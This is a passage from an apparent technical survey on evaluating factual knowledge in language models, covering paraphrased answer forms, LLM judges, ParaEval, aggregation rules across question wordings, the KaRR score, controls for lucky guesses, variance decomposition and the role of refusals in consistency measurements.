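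The answer whose forms have the largest total probability may not be the one the model produces. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* gives the example of an option with two forms at 0.25 each, which has a higher total than an option with a single form at 0.40, even though greedy decoding would output the single form. The summed probabilities and the model's actual answer both describe stated knowledge, but they can differ, so a tester has to report which one they measured.

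Taking the best form keeps an author's odd choice of words from lowering a model's score, but the probability remains split among the forms, so the United States still scores below Canada. In practice, summing the forms and taking the best one often pick the same answer. The summed probability of k forms is between one and k times that of the best form. With six forms per answer, the two rules can therefore pick different answers only if the probabilities of the answers' best forms are within a factor of six of each other.

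When the model writes its answer freely, the simplest approach is to accept any string on a list of correct forms. *What's in a Name?* (2021) took such lists from Freebase, a large database of facts, whose other names for Sun Life Stadium include "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Pro Player Stadium". This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses any correct form that the database lacks.

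A judge, usually a second language model, can grade answers without a list of correct forms. If the answers are random samples, the share it accepts estimates the total probability of all correct forms, including those nobody thought of. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable such judges are on hard mathematics problems, where software can check the answers by fixed rules. It measured agreement with those checks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. A judge with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it could compare each answer with the correct one. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the correct answer but only 0.72 without it. A multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26, mainly because the model being tested picked the right option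 for problems it could not solve on its own.

Mathematical answers are easier to compare than names. For factual answers, Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of their judge's decisions by hand. They estimated that 91 to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct, depending on the relation, and that it rejected almost no correct answers. Judges still make errors, which a tester has to count separately.

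Wrong answers are harder to group because they have no reference answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) puts two answers in one group if an automatic check finds that each entails the other. The check is slightly lenient, so it may match A with B and B with C but not A with C, and the groups can then depend on the order of comparison. The paper reports that this rarely causes trouble in practice.

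### ParaEval: the best form of every option

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* introduces ParaEval, a method that applies the best-form rule to multiple-choice tests. Claude Opus 4.6 writes five paraphrases for each option, right or wrong. The tested model scores all of them along with the original, and each option keeps its highest score:

score(option i) = max over j = 0, …, 5 of log P(form j of option i | question).

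The option with the highest score is the model's answer. The program removes duplicates and any paraphrase that matches a form of another option.

To test the method, the researchers trained models that should have the same factual knowledge. They trained one set on English web text and another on a Spanish translation of it, at sizes of one, three and eight billion parameters. Each language had its own tokenizer, with nearly the same average number of characters per token. They trained another one-billion-parameter model on English text translated into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but not the language. Any difference between these models' scores should mostly reflect wording. The match is not perfect, since three AI judges rated the Spanish translation 4.5 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning.

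The table shows accuracy in percent for the models with one billion parameters. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Test | Models compared | Original options | Gap | ParaEval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | English, Spanish | 72.3, 70.0 | 2.3 | 70.5, 70.2 | 0.3 |
| MMLU | English, Spanish | 33.5, 30.9 | 2.7 | 34.4, 33.9 | 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | English, Spanish | 44.4, 43.6 | 0.8 | 41.3, 41.5 | −0.2 |
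| ARC-Easy | English, reworded English | 72.3, 70.0 | 2.3 | 70.4, 70.3 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | English, reworded English | 44.5, 40.1 | 4.4 | 41.5, 42.7 | −1.2 |

Most of the gaps nearly vanish, but the 4.4-point gap on HellaSwag reverses and shrinks. The comparison between the two English models is the most persuasive, because differences between languages cannot explain it.

Some scores fell, with the English model losing nearly two points on ARC-Easy and about three on HellaSwag. On ARC-Easy, ParaEval changed 102 of the model's wrong answers to right ones and 149 of its right answers to wrong ones. A question about identifying minerals shows how ParaEval can help. The right option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", had a log probability of −28.9, lower than the −11.6 for "Weigh the mineral". A paraphrase of the right option, "Streak test", scored −10.6, which was high enough to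 make the model's answer correct.

In a question about speed, rewording the options had the opposite effect. The correct option, "They slow down", originally scored −9.9 and beat "They speed up", which scored −12.5. When the options were reworded as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", they scored −8.2 and −8.1, so the wrong one won and the original success turned out to have depended on the wording. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't mean the method has failed, since some of the lost points had been earned because the wrong options were awkwardly worded and easy to reject.

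The result depends heavily on the scoring rule. Averaging the log probabilities of an option's forms, instead of taking the best, widened the ARC-Easy gap to 4.8 points, because a single awkward form can lower the average. Summing the probabilities gave a gap of 0.6, close to the best-form result. Dividing each log probability by the string's length is a common way to correct for longer strings being less likely. With this correction, ParaEval reduced the gap only from 4.3 to 2.5 points, so the gap's near-disappearance depends partly on leaving length uncorrected. However, short forms do not account for the whole effect. ParaEval picked the shortest option no more often than ordinary scoring did, and always picking the shortest was right only about 25% of the time.

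The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the wording of the options. With an English prompt and no solved examples, the ARC-Easy gap between English and Spanish was 5.3 points. Giving the Spanish model a Spanish prompt reduced the gap to 4.0, and five solved examples reduced it to 1.8 in that run. Both reductions came before ParaEval changed any options.

The gap between English and Spanish shrinks less for large public models. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, it fell from 4.4 to 3.1 points for Qwen2.5 72B and from 7.3 to 6.3 for LLaMA 3.1 70B. These models were not trained on matched English and Spanish text, so much of the remaining gap may be a real difference in knowledge.

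The researchers also extended the lists of accepted answers for TriviaQA, whose trivia questions models answer in their own words. For the smallest models, the gap fell from 6.1 to 4.4 points, though the prompt changed at the same time. When three AI judges graded the answers, the gap fell below two points at every model size, which suggests that the longer lists still missed many correct forms.

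### Why wrong answers need their other forms too

Paraphrasing only the right option raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, and raised it much more on MMLU. On MMLU, the smallest English model scored 33.3% with the original options, 34.0% when every option had paraphrases, and 62.5% when only the right option had them.

Most of the increase can be explained by the extra chances the right option gets when only its paraphrases are counted, although *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* takes such increases as a sign that many errors come from wording and not from missing knowledge. With four options and one string each, a model that knows nothing and scores every string at random would pick the right option a quarter of the time. If the right option has six strings and the three wrong ones have one each, six of the nine strings are right, and the chance rises to 67%. With six strings for every option,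 it is a quarter again. Real paraphrases resemble each other, so they do not give six independent chances, but the 62.5% on MMLU is close to what pure guessing would produce when only the right option has extra strings.

ParaEval largely avoids this bias by treating all options alike. The exception is that Claude also answers each question in its own words, and the program adds that answer, if correct, to the forms of the right option only. The effect on ARC-Easy was evidently small, since paraphrasing raised the English model's log probabilities by an average of 1.79 for wrong options and 1.50 for right ones.

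Questions about facts usually come without a list of options, so the tester has to find competing answers, most easily by sampling from the model. A tester who adds up the scores of every name for Volvo must do the same for each competing answer, for example by combining "BMW" with "BMW Group". Otherwise, the longer list of names for Volvo will make the model look more knowledgeable than it is.

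## Combining results over wordings into one score per fact

Once every answer is graded, the tester has several results for each fact and needs a rule for combining them into one score. The choice of rule can change the reported amount of knowledge by a factor of two or more.

### Four rules for counting right answers

In the invented results below, 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Fact | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Share right (p) |
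|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

A tester who used only one wording would report an accuracy of 25% with wording 2 or 5, 50% with wording 1 or 3, and 75% with wording 4. With all five, the score depends on the *aggregation rule*, the rule the tester uses to summarise the last column. In the formulas, N is the number of facts and pᵢ is the share of right answers for fact i.

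| Rule | Formula | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-wording accuracy | Share of facts with pᵢ > 0 | Can at least one wording draw out the answer? | 75% |
| All-wordings accuracy | Share of facts with pᵢ = 1 | Does the model answer correctly however the question is put? | 25% |
| Mean accuracy | (p₁ + … + p_N) / N | How often is the answer to a randomly chosen wording right? | 45% |
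| Majority vote | Share of facts with pᵢ > ½ | Does the model answer correctly more often than not? | 50% |

Three of the rules only apply a cutoff to p, so readers can work out all four results if a tester publishes p for every fact. The cutoffs discard much of the information in p. Any-wording accuracy gives fact C the same credit as fact A, though a single lucky guess is enough to earn it. Under all-wordings accuracy, one faulty wording is enough to fail a fact, and fact B scores the same as fact D.

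Mean accuracy averages over the wordings of each fact before averaging over facts. Pooling all the answers instead would give more weight to facts with more wordings. If a model answers all ten wordings of one fact correctly and both wordings of another incorrectly, its mean accuracy is 50%, but its pooled accuracy is 83% (10 of 12 answers).

A majority vote can be taken over grades or over the answers themselves. Suppose five wordings of a question about the capital of Australia produce Canberra twice and Sydney, Melbourne and Perth once each. The fact fails a vote over grades, with three wrong answers against two right ones, but passes a vote over answers, because Canberra is the most common. Faghih and colleagues vote over grades. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), which puts each fact into five rephrased templates, describes voting over answers with a minimum level of agreement, such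 as two identical answers, below which the vote returns no answer. Its experiments instead select an answer by the model's confidence, a method that always returns an answer, though sometimes one based on a single template.

### How the number of wordings affects the score

Adding wordings can only raise any-wording accuracy and only lower all-wordings accuracy. If a model has an independent 20% chance of answering each wording of a fact correctly, it gets at least one right 67% of the time with five wordings and 89% of the time with ten. If the chance is 90%, it gets every wording right 59% of the time with five and 35% with ten. Results on real wordings are not independent, so the scores change more slowly as wordings are added, but in the same direction. Any-wording and all-wordings figures are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of wordings, while mean accuracy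 does not systematically rise or fall with the number of wordings.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) is one of the few works to examine how many wordings are enough. It tested models on 30 paraphrases of each question, drew smaller sets from those 30, and found that the labels it gave to individual questions settled at about ten. By simple sampling theory, if a model gets a fact right on half of all possible wordings, ten random wordings estimate p with a standard error of 0.16. That is a crude estimate for one fact, but averaged over 1,000 such facts, the standard error in mean accuracy is only half a percentage point. A few wordings per fact are therefore enough to score a whole benchmark, but finding out which particular facts a model has takes many more.

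### Ranking before or after averaging

Some tests rank a list of candidate answers by probability instead of having the model write its own answer. The tester can rank the candidates separately for each wording and average the results, or average each candidate's scores over the wordings and rank once.

Ranking candidates within each wording and then averaging over wordings makes the estimate steadier but does not raise its expected value. If wordings are random draws from a pool in which the model gets a share p right, the expected score is p with either one wording or five. With five independent draws, the variance falls to a fifth of its value with one. The same holds for the measure of knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues define, which ranks candidates within each paraphrase before averaging. More paraphrases would make their estimate of stated knowledge more precise, but would raise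 it only if the one wording they used was worse than average.

Averaging first can change the answer itself. Here are invented probabilities for three candidates for the capital of Australia.

| Candidate | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Canberra ranks second in all three wordings, so this fact counts as wrong even under any-wording accuracy. But Canberra has the highest average, because Sydney scores low in wording 2 and Melbourne scores low in the other two. Averaging removes errors that differ between wordings. If Sydney had ranked first in all three, it would also have had the highest average.

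The kind of average can also change which answer wins. In the DirectX example from Jiang and colleagues, BERT gave Microsoft, the correct answer, probabilities of about 0.11, 0.17 and 0.11 across the three wordings. It gave Intel 0.35 with "developed by", 0.10 with "created by" and at most 0.04 with "___ released the DirectX", where Intel was not among the top five. The ordinary average is 0.13 for Microsoft and at least 0.15 for Intel, so Intel wins because of its high probability with "developed by". Averaging the logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the three probabilities and taking the cube root, gives 0.13 for Microsoft and at most 0.11 for Intel, so Microsoft wins.

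Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of average on their prompts from Wikipedia and found that averaging logarithms worked better. They suggest this is because it penalises any candidate that even one prompt makes very unlikely. The penalty also applies to right answers, so one very bad wording can give a low score to a fact that every other wording supports.

Averaging over more prompts did not always improve accuracy. With the Wikipedia and hand-written prompts combined, BERT-base was right on 31.6% of facts using the top-ranked prompt for each relation, 35.9% averaging the top three, and 35.1% averaging the top five. For BERT-large the figures were 39.4%, 40.6% and 38.4%. When Jiang and colleagues trained the weights instead, one prompt tended to get most of the weight. For the manufacturer relation, "[Y] introduced the [X]" got 0.59 of it.

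ParaEval also combines scores before ranking, but it rewords the answers instead of the questions and takes the maximum score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* defends this choice by arguing that the maximum tests whether a model knows a fact in any form, while an average tests whether it does well in every form. This argument is weaker for question wordings. In the Australian example, Canberra's maximum is 0.40 and both rivals reach 0.50, so taking the maximum would let one overconfident error decide the result.

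Averaging probabilities over the wordings before choosing an answer requires output probabilities for the same candidates after every wording. It also produces a result that ordinary users don't see, since people rarely ask a question five ways and pool the answers. The pooled result still counts as stated knowledge because it comes entirely from the model's outputs, but it should be reported in a separate column from the accuracy of the answers a user would get.

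### KaRR, a probabilistic score

*Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines wordings and answer forms into a score called the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR). It measures how much more likely the right answer becomes when the prompt contains both the subject and the relation than when one is missing.

For the fact that Shakespeare's occupation was playwright, the method collects names for the subject ("William Shakespeare", "Swan of Avon"), templates for the relation ("worked as a") and names for the object ("playwright", "dramatist"). Each combination of a subject name and a template is a wording b. The probability of the object o, given the subject s and relation r, is a weighted average over wordings of the summed probabilities of the object's names a:

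P(o | s, r) = Σ_b w(b) × Σ_a P(a | b).

The weight w(b) is proportional to the probability that the model itself would produce the wording. "Swan of Avon" therefore counts for less than "William Shakespeare" if the model finds it less likely, and long wordings tend to count for less than short ones. The score then compares this probability with two baselines:

KaRR = √( P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ).

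P(o | s) is the probability of the object when the text pairs the subject with other relations, as in "Shakespeare married a". P(o | r) is its probability when the text pairs the relation with other subjects, as in "Dante worked as a". The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Fact | P(o given s, r) | P(o given s) | P(o given r) | KaRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, occupation, playwright | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 30 |
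| Jean Marais, native language, French | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4.2 |

Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its score exceeds 22. By this rule, the model knows Shakespeare's occupation but not the native language of the actor Marais, even though "French" has the higher probability. They chose Marais because a model could guess the answer from the name. Dividing by P(o | s) lowers the score if the name alone makes "French" likely, and dividing by P(o | r) lowers it if the template alone does. Neither baseline fully removes the effect of a guess that depends on both, such as inferring the language from a French-sounding name only when the question is about language.

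The correction can also be too strong. Even if the model gave "French" a probability of 1, the baselines in the table would limit the score to 1 / √(0.10 × 0.20), or 7.1. With a cutoff of 22, a model can never get credit for a fact whose object is that common.

The KaRR study covered 20 models and 10,691 facts from 600 relations, with an average of 5.8 templates per relation. The share of facts above the cutoff ranged from 3.2% for T5-large to 23.1% for OPT 175B. For LLaMA 13B, it was 13.9% with the two ratios combined, 45.4% with only the ratio that removes the relation, and 6.0% with only the ratio that removes the subject. Stating the relation often made the right answer much more likely, but naming the subject seldom did. This would be expected if the model predicts the right kind of answer but often not the right one, although the limit on common objects may also lower the 6.0% figure.

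Dong and colleagues checked the score against human judgment by having annotators write about ten prompts for each of 410 facts and other annotators rate the answers of GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Tau is 1 if the rankings order every pair the same way, 0 if they agree no more than by chance, and −1 if one reverses the other.

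| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| KaRR | 0.43 |
| Average probability over prompts | 0.32 |
| ParaRel's combined accuracy and consistency | 0.22 |
| Single LAMA prompt, top answer | 0.17 |

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.43 would mean that KaRR and the annotators ordered about 71% of pairs the same way, compared with 66% for the plain average. Dong and colleagues call this correlation strong, but the improvement over the plain average is real but modest, and it comes from one small model. They also report that KaRR flagged 95% of the facts that people judged the model did not reliably know. That figure means little without the number of false alarms, because a method that flagged every fact would score 100%.

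The baselines look better in a test with false facts. Dong and colleagues replaced correct objects with wrong ones that GPT2-XL often produces for the same template. The single LAMA prompt accepted 3.8% of both the false and the true facts, so it did not separate them. KaRR accepted 1.9% of the false facts and 16.9% of the true ones. The plain average accepted none of the false facts but only 7.5% of the true ones.

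KaRR does not compare the right answer with other possible answers. In the invented example, "playwright" passes with a probability of 0.30 even if the model gives "poet" 0.50 and would answer "poet" when asked. A high score therefore shows that the model links the subject, relation and object, not that it will state the fact. The method also needs many model runs per fact and access to output probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

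### What the rules give for real models

The four counting rules need only graded answers, so they work for any model. Faghih and colleagues report results for all four rules, along with accuracy on the original wording. The table gives percentages for some of their 13 models.

| Model and test | All wordings | Original wording | Mean | Majority vote | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 25.0 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 49.2 |
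| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 7.6 | 19.8 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 58.5 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 13.1 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 | 37.8 | 63.0 |

The three middle columns differ by less than four points in every row, while the outer two are 23 to 46 points apart. Some spread is inevitable, since accuracy on any wording in a set must lie between the all-wordings and any-wording figures for that set. The informative part is its width. (The any-wording figures appear to cover only the paraphrases. Including the original would raise GPT-4.1's score on SimpleQA from 49.2% to about 50.9%.)

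Faghih and colleagues treat any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper bound on what a model knows. They argue that a model writing its own answer is very unlikely to guess correctly, because even a question about a capital has thousands of possible cities as answers. But models do not guess evenly among them.

Still, the table suggests that isolated lucky answers are not the main cause of the spread. GPT-4.1 got 24.2% of SimpleQA questions right on some wordings but not all, and those questions contribute 12.4 points to its mean accuracy, so it answered about half of their wordings correctly on average. The same calculation gives 42% to 56% for every row. If each of these questions had only one right answer among five or more wordings, the figure would be 20% or less. An average near half could also come from a mix of questions that a model almost always gets right and questions that it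 almost always gets wrong.

Accuracy stays nearly constant because gains and losses cancel out, as they did for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. When Faghih and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1's original grade on each SimpleQA question with the majority grade, the model lost credit for 11.3% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and gained credit for 7.2% of the rest. The losses and gains each amounted to a little over 4% of all questions, so accuracy changed by only 0.1 points.

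In an extreme case, Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% on TruthfulQA by either method, yet the grade changed on 23.1% of questions. About half of those changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt.

Reasoning at length before answering had mixed effects on factual questions. Faghih and colleagues found that it made the Qwen-3 models more accurate and more consistent on average across four tests, two of them in mathematics. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the share of grades that changed fell from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA but rose from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA.

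They also tried to use the spread to improve answers by having a model write several paraphrases of a question and then give one answer with all of them in context. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of right answers for six of seven models. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8%, and GPT-3.5 from 9.2% to 12.3%. But GPT-3.5's wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so its gain may come from guessing more often rather than from better recall.

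### Why sensitivity indices do not measure knowledge

Some indices measure how much a model's behaviour changes between wordings, regardless of what it knows. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) takes the answer a model gives to one wording and computes how much its log probability changes when an equivalent wording replaces the original, then divides by the answer's length and averages over all pairs of wordings. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence every time scores zero, the best possible result. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages the difference in correctness over pairs of prompts. If c of k answers are right, the score for a question is c(k − c) divided by the number of pairs, k(k − 1)/2. For the four facts at the start of this section, that gives 0 for A, 0.6 for B,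 0.4 for C and 0 for D. The fact the model always gets right and the one it never gets right have the same score, and B looks less stable than C although the model answers it correctly three times as often. These indices help judge how carefully a user must phrase a question, but they can help separate unstable recall from missing knowledge only alongside an accuracy figure.

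## Separating real recall from guessing, refusals and grading errors

A model that never learned a fact can still answer one wording correctly by luck, and every extra wording gives it another chance. If each answer has an independent chance g of being right by luck, then any-wording accuracy over n wordings credits an unknown fact with probability

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ.

| Chance of a lucky answer per wording | 1 wording | 5 wordings | 10 wordings | 30 wordings |
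|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 78.5% |

Suppose a model knows 30% of the facts in a test and has a 5% chance (g) of guessing each of the others on any one wording. With ten wordings, the probability of crediting an unknown fact at least once (G) is 0.401, so the any-wording accuracy (A) is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.401, or 58%. A tester who knows g can recover the share of known facts as (A − G) / (1 − G), which gives 30%. The result depends heavily on g. If the tester took g to be 3% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 43%.

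Real guesses are not independent across wordings. If a model makes the same guess on every wording, it gets credit for no more unknown facts with ten wordings than with one. But if that guess is right, the fact also counts as correct under all-wordings accuracy. Requiring agreement between wordings therefore removes lucky guesses that vary with the wording, but not consistent ones.

### Can a model guess an open answer?

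Faghih and colleagues dismiss guessing in open-ended answers because so many answers are possible, and they treat one correct answer among the paraphrases as strong evidence of knowledge. That inference holds only if the model's guesses and the correct answers both vary widely.

Native language and nationality don't meet that condition. A model that always answers "French" is right on more than half of LAMA's native-language facts without knowing anything about the individuals. If 40% of the people in a nationality test are American, 20% British and 10% French, and a model guesses in the same proportions, each guess has at least a 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 21%, chance of being right. With ten independent guesses, the model would name the right nationality at least once for 99% of the Americans, 89% of the British and 65% of the French. Those three groups alone would give it credit for 64% of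 the people in the test.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of extra tries using false facts they had built from GPT2-XL's common predictions. When they accepted any of the model's top ten answers instead of only the top one, the share of false facts credited rose from 3.8% to 64.3%, although only about 17% of the true facts passed. This is close to a worst case because they chose false objects that the model tends to produce. The ten answers also came from one prompt rather than ten wordings.

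Faghih and colleagues' argument holds up much better on SimpleQA. The smallest model they tested, Qwen-3 0.6B, attempted 54% of the paraphrased questions when it reasoned before answering. It got 0.3% of them right, and answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 1.2% of questions. Even if all of its correct answers were lucky guesses, guessing could not explain most of GPT-4.1's any-wording accuracy of 49.2% unless GPT-4.1 guesses far better. It probably guesses somewhat better, because it knows more about which answers are plausible.

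Lucky answers are harder to rule out on TruthfulQA, where the same small model was right on 20.5% of paraphrases and on at least one paraphrase for 35.3% of questions. Some of these correct answers must reflect knowledge, because the questions concern familiar topics. But a general denial, such as "nothing happens", is a correct answer to some questions, and a model can produce it without knowing the particular fact. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the chance of a lucky answer separately for each relation or type of question.

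### Three controls for guessing

Asking a question in several wordings gives the model extra tries, and the simplest control is to give it the same number of tries with one wording. The tester draws ten samples from one wording, then one sample from each of ten wordings at the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the samples are). If the model is right at least once on 42% of facts with one wording and 55% with ten, rewording accounts for only the 13-point difference.

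In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six wordings. The single wording was a randomly chosen paraphrase, so neither condition used the benchmark's original wording. They did not report any-wording accuracy, but measured how often the six answers disagreed more on a question the model got wrong than on one it got right, where 50% is chance level. For GPT-3.5, disagreement across wordings was a better sign of error than disagreement across repeated samples. Using six wordings instead of one raised the rate from 79.0% to 84.9% on TriviaQA and from 66.8% to 69.6% on Natural Questions.

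Their other result is harder to interpret. Llama 2's chat version answered TriviaQA questions in two wordings, with six samples of each, and 38.0% of the variation in its answers lay between the wordings. The expected share would be 16.7% if wording made no difference. However, the formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes this share 50% whenever all twelve answers are the same. If the 38.0% is an average over questions, easy questions that got the same answer every time could account for much of the excess.

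Faghih and colleagues did not run the repeated-sampling control. They used greedy decoding and describe repeated sampling as complementary to their method, not directly comparable. Their any-wording figures therefore show that the model can answer correctly under some wording, but sampling the original wording several times might also have produced the right answer.

Invented subjects provide another control. The tester makes up people or places, assigns each an answer drawn from the real facts in the same relation, and runs the usual wordings. The model cannot know these "facts", so the share it gets right estimates how often a guess is correct. The invented names should resemble the real ones. If the real test includes many French-sounding names, the control needs invented French-sounding names, most of them paired with "French", or it will miss correct guesses based on the name. The estimate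 will still be too low if the model declines to answer about unfamiliar names but guesses about familiar ones.

A tester can also require more than one right answer. The table shows how often a fact passes at different cutoffs when tested with ten independent wordings.

| Chance of a right answer per wording | At least 1 right | At least 2 right | At least 3 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, 0.1% | 1.0% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
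| Guess, 5% | 40.1% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Guess, 30% | 97.2% | 85.1% | 61.7% |
| Known fact, 20% | 89.3% | 62.4% | 32.2% |

Requiring three right answers almost eliminates credit for guesses that are right 5% of the time, but it also rejects two thirds of the facts that the model knows but recalls on only one wording in five. If guesses for a relation are right 30% of the time, no cutoff helps, because guesses pass more often than those facts do. The tester has to exclude the relation or compare the answers with those for other subjects, as KaRR does.

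The tester has to fix the cutoff before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could report almost any figure between all-wordings and any-wording accuracy, which are 25% and 49% for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Dong and colleagues used a sample of 200 facts to set KaRR's cutoff at 22, the value at which the share of facts counted as known matched the share in human ratings.

### Splitting the variation into fact, wording and sampling

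Sampling each wording more than once also shows whether a model's inconsistent answers come from the wording or from random variation between samples. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering fact E correctly on every wording, while for fact F it is always right on half of the wordings and always wrong on the other half. With one sample for each of ten wordings, both facts get about five right answers. With two samples per wording, the two answers are always both right or both wrong for F, but only half of the time for E.

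Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out a general model of this kind. For one language model at one temperature, a simplified version is

y = μ + fact + wording + (fact × wording) + noise.

Here y is the score of one answer, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and μ is the overall average. The fact term is how much easier or harder the fact is than average. The wording term covers templates that work better or worse for every fact, and the interaction covers wordings that help with some facts but not others. The noise is the variation between repeated samples of the same fact and wording. The model assumes the terms are independent, so their variances add up to the total variance.

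| Data for each fact | What the tester can separate |
|---|---|
| One wording, one sample | Nothing |
| One wording, several samples | Facts from sampling noise |
| Several wordings, one sample each | Facts from wording and noise together |
| Several wordings, several samples each | Facts, wording and noise |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses data of the second kind, running a model repeatedly on the same questions. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use the third kind. They attribute roughly half of the variance in correctness to prompt changes for most open models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They describe the prompt share as an upper bound because it includes sampling noise. Their prompt changes include typos and stray punctuation as well as paraphrases. Paraphrases alone lowered accuracy on six multiple-choice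 tests by an average of only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, but 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs of every combination to estimate the noise.

The tester needs to use the same templates for every fact to separate the general effect of a wording from its effect on particular facts. If a language model rewrites each question individually, no two facts share a wording, so the tester can't tell the two effects apart.

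Messing points out that greedy decoding hides a model's uncertainty instead of removing it. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49, and a trivial rewording reverses these figures. Under greedy decoding, the output switches from right to wrong, which makes the wording seem decisive. Random samples would show that the model was almost evenly split with both wordings.

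Repeating a sample uses a call that could have tested another wording. For V wordings and R samples of each, the error variance of one fact's score is roughly the wording variance divided by V, plus the noise variance divided by V × R. Twenty wordings sampled once therefore give a more precise score than ten sampled twice, but wording effects can be separated from noise only with repeated samples. A reasonable compromise is to repeat samples on a small set of facts and use single samples elsewhere. In Messing's tests on MMLU, a design that asked every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as one that used a small pilot to decide how to allocate the same number of calls.

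The terms describe where variation appears, not what causes it. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) notes that an ambiguous question can make a model's samples vary more by spreading probability over several interpretations. Some of the noise can therefore come from the question.

### When the model declines to answer

Refusals are a separate source of inconsistency and can account for nearly all of it in weak models. Faghih and colleagues label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 1.7B answered 1.1% of the original questions correctly, and it answered at least one paraphrase correctly for only 2.4% of questions. Yet its label varied between wordings for 47% of questions. So for at least 44% of questions, the model switched only between a wrong answer and no answer.

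The table shows the same breakdown, in percent, for five models on SimpleQA. The third column is the difference between any-wording and all-wordings accuracy, so the split is approximate.

| Model | Questions with mixed labels | Involving a right answer | Only wrong answers and refusals | Paraphrases not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 23 | 10 | 64 |
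| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 13 | 27 | 65 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 33 | 6 | 27 | 55 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 47 | 2 | 45 | 69 |

GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3 8B look about equally unstable when measured by their share of mixed labels. But most of GPT-4.1's changes involve a right answer, which may mean it recalls the fact unreliably, while LLaMA mostly switches between answering wrongly and not attempting the question.

Refusals can also make rewording appear to damage recall. GPT-4o answered 19.8% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly and 17.4% of the paraphrases. Its wrong answers also fell, from 24.4% to 19.1%, while its refusals rose from 55.8% to 63.6%. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose from 45% to 48%. This figure stayed at 20% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4.1. For these models, average accuracy dropped because they attempted fewer questions.

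The same check changes the interpretation of results from the self-paraphrasing test, in which a model writes several versions of a question before answering. The percentages below are for part of SimpleQA, before and after.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 45 → 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 19 → 15 |
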